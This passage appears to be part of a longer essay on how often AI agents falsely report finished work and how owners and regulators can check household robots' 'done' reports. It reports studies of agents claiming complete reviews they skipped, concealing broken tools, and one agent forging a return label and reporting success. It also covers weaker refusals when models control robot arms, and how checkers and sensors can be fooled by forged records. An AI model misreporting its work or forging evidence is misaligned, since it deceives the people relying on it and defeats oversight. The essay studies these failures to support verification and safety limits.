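Programming agents provide far more data on reports that contradict the record, because a computer logs everything they do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's working memory, no tool was broken, and the instructions asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers compared the final report with the log, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

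Agents failed to review at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. Agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. A report counts as misleading if it contradicts the agent's own log, so classifying it doesn't require guessing the agent's intent.

The last column of the next table gives the chance that a review was complete when the agent mentioned no gap. It assumes that no agent that covered every file mentioned a gap.

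| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Misleading report | Complete, if no gap mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 40% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 74% | 20% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 55% | 37% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered everything. Making the agents delegate parts of the work to copies of themselves improved coverage, but a large majority of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

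The rate is lower in everyday work, though still high. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims, 69.3% overstated success. One agent changed some code and, without establishing that the change worked, reported that it ensured a database's tables would exist before other programs looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine was discarding every command it was supposed to run.

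Older models also hid failures. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) disabled the tool that 11 of them needed to open a file. GPT-4.1 disclosed the problem most often, but still failed to mention it in 27.5% of cases. Kimi-K2 failed to mention it in 97.5%. Changing the instructions helped only a little, and strict answer formats, such as multiple choice, made concealment more common. The status line that Sethi and colleagues added was also a strict format, but it had a place for "FAILED", which may be why it worked much better.

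### What may not carry over to robots

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes this behaviour mainly to training that rewards models for work that looks good on tasks that are hard to check. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how such a reward can arise. A user asked an agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote a fake label, sent it under the original file name, and reported success. The automatic test gave the second agent the higher score for completing the task.

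If Redwood Research is right, robots should misreport less on chores whose results are easy to check. An owner can see at once that the sink is still full, but not whether the robot disinfected the worktop or tried all the windows before it reported that the house was locked. Those last two jobs are much more like a file review.

Robots' records are also less conclusive than those of programming agents. A log can prove that a programming agent never opened a file, but a record that a robot's gripper closed at 14:02 doesn't prove that it was holding a plate. So a larger share of robots' false reports are probably mistakes, and the deliberate ones are harder to expose. Some robots don't compose reports at all. A vision-language-action model only outputs movements, so its "done" signal comes from whatever success detector the engineers attached. That detector can be wrong about whether the task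 succeeded, but it can't give a false account of where the robot went.

The 37% and 80% figures are a good reason to measure how often a household robot's reports are false before trusting them, particularly when the same general-purpose models control the robot. The figures are poor estimates of that rate themselves.

### What "done" is worth

Suppose a robot succeeds at 60% of its tasks. It says "done" after 98% of its successes and also after 40% of its failures. Out of 100 tasks, it says "done" after about 59 of the 60 successes and 16 of the 40 failures. That makes 75 reports of success, of which 59 are true, so "done" means a 79% chance that the task is done. In general, if s is the success rate, a the share of successes reported as successes and b the share of failures reported as successes:

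chance that "done" is true = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Now the robot moves to a new place where it succeeds at only 30% of tasks. Even if its reporting habits stay the same, it says "done" after about 29 successes and 28 failures in every 100 tasks, so only 51% of those reports are correct. The owner couldn't tell from the robot's manner that its reports had become so unreliable. If the new surroundings also make it misjudge more of its failures, so that it reports 60% of them as successes, only 41% of its "done" reports are correct.

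The robot's "not done" reports are much more reliable in the new place than its success reports. In the familiar place, it reports "not done" after 24 failures and about one success, so these reports are right 95% of the time. In the new place, they are right 99% of the time. People can rely on this robot's reports of failure almost anywhere, but the value of its success reports depends on where it is.

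### A record from similar conditions

To use the formula, an owner needs the three rates measured in conditions like her own. A maker's average over all homes isn't enough, as the drop from 79% to 51% shows. If a robot's success rate ranges from 70% to 95% across ten kitchens, and its reporting rates are the same as above, its "done" reports are correct 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the kitchen. In an eleventh kitchen, it would be prudent to start by assuming 85%.

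The kind of task matters as much as the place. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among those that Zhang and colleagues' test could decide, but it misled in 59% of its incomplete file reviews. In every one of those misleading reviews, the model explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and both tests count explicit false claims. But the jobs in Zhang and colleagues' test were everyday ones, such as sorting email, with some added pressure or obstacle. A buyer who read only one of these results would badly misjudge what to expect on the other kind of job, so a certificate that a model is "honest" is of little use unless it specifies the kind of work it covers.

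No two homes are alike, and a robot that has just arrived has no record in this one, but the owner can start one by checking its first reports herself. If only 51% of its "done" reports are true, checking three gives her an 87% chance of finding at least one false report, so a severe drop would probably show up within days. Confirming that the robot is reliable takes longer. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of its success reports are true, she would need to check 29 reports without finding a false one, which would take about a month of daily loads.

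### The cost of checking

People buy robots to save time, and an owner who inspects everything the robot does saves less of it. Whether inspection is worth her time depends on the success rate. Suppose a look at the rack takes one minute, and a failure that she discovers late costs 10 minutes more than one she discovers at once. For the robot above, the totals per 100 tasks are:

| Success rate | "Done" reports | False ones | Time to check them all | Time lost without checking |
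|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 2 | 95 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 60% | 75 | 16 | 75 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 30% | 57 | 28 | 57 minutes | 280 minutes |

At a success rate of 95%, then, the case against checking is correct. The owner would spend an hour and a half to save 20 minutes. At the two lower rates she comes out ahead by checking, and she still does far less work than if she had loaded the dishes herself. The rule is to check whenever

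chance that "done" is false × extra cost of a late discovery > cost of checking

With these figures, checking is worthwhile whenever a robot's "done" reports are correct less than 90% of the time. If discovering a failure late wastes 100 minutes instead of 10, perhaps because food has spoiled in an open refrigerator, the threshold rises to 99%, and even the best of these robots needs checking.

Discovering false claims late made extra work for the developers in Yang, He and colleagues' study. After a user challenged a false claim, sorting it out took 4.3 more messages from the user on average and 12.71 minutes of the agent's recorded working time, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking. These figures cover only false claims that someone caught.

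The objection is strongest where checking a job means doing it again. If a robot reports that it has inspected 40 rooms for leaks, only a second inspection of all 40 can fully confirm the report. Checking a random sample takes much less work and can reveal skipped rooms, if a later visit can show whether the robot was there. If the robot skipped eight rooms, a person who checks five at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking ten raises the chance to 92%. A manager can also borrow the method of Smyth and colleagues and plant a fault, such as a wet patch under one sink, to see whether the robot reports it.

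Sampling also suits the reliable robot in the top row. Checking one report in ten would take about 10 minutes per 100 tasks and show whether the 98% still holds after a software update.

### Sensors that the controller does not interpret

An owner who doubts a report might ask the robot whether it is sure. The robot will probably look at the same scene with the same camera and network and repeat any mistake, so its second answer adds almost no information. If the two answers were independent, a second "done" in the new place would raise the chance of success from 51% to 72%.

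A sensor that bypasses the robot's controller can make it much easier to tell whether the robot's report is correct. Suppose a scale under the rack compares the weight with that of a full load, and passes 95% of good loads and 10% of bad ones. If its errors are unrelated to the robot's, a "done" that the scale confirms has a 91% chance of being correct in the new place. For the private office, a contact sensor on the door would settle the question regardless of what the robot reported.

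The scale has drawbacks besides its price. In a home with a 95% success rate, it would wrongly flag about five good loads for every two false reports it caught. It also can't detect a chipped glass. People have to keep its readings where the controller can't alter them, because a forged record can pass a simple check. When the agent forged the return label, anyone who checked only that a file with the right name had been sent would have found nothing wrong.

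A program can also compare the robot's report with its log. Yang, He and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build such a checker for programming agents. It breaks a report into claims and looks for evidence for each one. Its macro-F1 score was 93.06%, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. This makes routine checking practical, but the checker only catches reports that contradict the log. If the plate is on the floor but the log records it as in the rack, a report that repeats the log will pass, so the robot also needs the outside sensor.

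### Doubt may stop the work, confidence may not remove a safeguard

A robot that reports doubt should be able to stop without anyone's permission, but no safeguard for people should switch off because a robot reports confidence. Unfounded confidence can injure someone, while unfounded doubt wastes a few minutes. The figures for "done" and "not done" also suggest that a robot's positive reports are less reliable than its negative ones.

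Suppose a robot must check that no child is in the kitchen before it handles knives. If it checks ten times a day and wrongly finds the room empty once in every 1,000 checks, it will make between three and four such errors a year. If a separate presence sensor misses one child in 100 and the two fail independently, both will be wrong about once in 27 years. Letting the robot ignore the sensor whenever its confidence was at least 99% would give up most of that protection, because the dangerous errors are the ones in which the robot is confident.

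This rule also has drawbacks. An overly cautious robot may stop so often that its owner stops responding, and a mischievous guest could halt it by waving a hand in front of its camera. Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil makes things worse, so it has to reach a safe state by putting the pan down, turning off the hob and moving back. If the robot raises too many false alarms, engineers should improve its estimates or accept that it will catch fewer failures, as with any alarm threshold.

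People can relax safeguards as evidence of safety builds up. If a thousand checked tasks show that a robot handles glasses safely, people may reasonably let it work faster. They would be relying on the checked outcomes, which the robot's own confidence can't replace.

### Operating limits set from outside

Operating limits are the written conditions under which a robot has been shown to work and is allowed to work, including which rooms, which objects, how much weight, and how close to people. The model itself could enforce these limits, since current models refuse many dangerous requests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested whether models still refuse such requests when they control a robot.

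Across hazardous tasks, the models refused 73% of text requests from a user and 84% of text requests that described a robot. When they controlled a simulated arm, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on the method of control. A lack of information doesn't explain the drop. Given the same list of objects, the models refused requests involving a burner, a toaster and a brick in 51, 53 and 68 of 70 text samples, respectively, but in none of the trials with one form of robot control. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 76% and 100% of the text requests, but none in their 201 trials with the real arm.

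These results are about refusing rather than reporting. But they and Bhamidipaty and colleagues' experiments show the same gap between what a model does in conversation and what it does when controlling a robot, so a text test cannot justify leaving the limits on the robot to the model's judgment. A lock on the knife drawer would have kept the knife from the toddler whether Haiku 5.5 misunderstood the scene or understood it and went ahead. A cap on the motor's force or a boundary that cuts the power also works without anyone having to establish what the model believed.

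Limits of this kind exclude some work the robot could have done. If the knife drawer is locked, for example, a person has to put the knives away. The person who chooses the limits can also overlook things, so limiting what the robot can reach and how hard it can push is better than listing forbidden situations. Makers will want to widen the limits as their robots improve, which is reasonable if they first test the robots under the wider conditions.

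### Standards and law

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that is best known from driverless cars, requires a maker to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard sets no pass mark for performance, so much depends on who examines the argument. A maker could include the claim that its robot asks for help when it is unsure, but would have to support it with evidence. An obvious figure for an assessor to request would be the share of failures that the robot reports as successes.

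The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It sets requirements for machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves through learning. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time to keep them safe. The control systems must also record data about the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. This data must be kept for a year so that it can help prove the machine conforms if authorities ask.

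The requirement about task and space is an operating limit in the sense used here, and it applies however confident the robot is. The records are for regulators, so a buyer who wants to know how often the robot reports "done" when it hasn't finished the task in homes like hers still has to ask the maker.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that rules written for conventional robots suit highly autonomous machines poorly, especially machines that keep learning, because safety tests assume that the product on sale will go on behaving like the one that was tested. They also found that the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act overlap in confusing ways. Their proposals include compulsory testing and certification, and clearer rules about who pays when a robot causes harm. Liability affects how far people can rely on a robot's report, because if the owner pays for any damage,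 the maker loses little when its robot reports success too readily.

### When many robots need help at once

All these rules send more questions to people, so enough staff have to be available to answer them. The San Francisco power cut described earlier showed that a whole fleet can quickly send more requests than staff can handle.

Suppose a company supports 200 household robots. Each asks for help twice in a ten-hour day, and each request takes three minutes. On average two operators are busy, and if the requests are unrelated, six are enough over 99% of the time. Then a faulty update makes 80 of the robots ask at the same moment. Six operators would need 40 minutes to clear the queue. With 24 operators it would take 10 minutes, but on a normal day an average of 22 would be idle.

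Few companies will pay for that, and they don't have to if each robot can stay in its safe state without harm until an operator is free. A robot standing beside a half-loaded dishwasher can wait 40 minutes, but one helping a person out of the bath can't wait at all. The company can therefore answer urgent requests first, keep extra staff on call, and use robots for jobs that can't wait only where somebody is close enough to step in. It can also install each update on 5% of the fleet first. The same fault would then cause about four requests instead of 80, and the six operators could answer them immediately.
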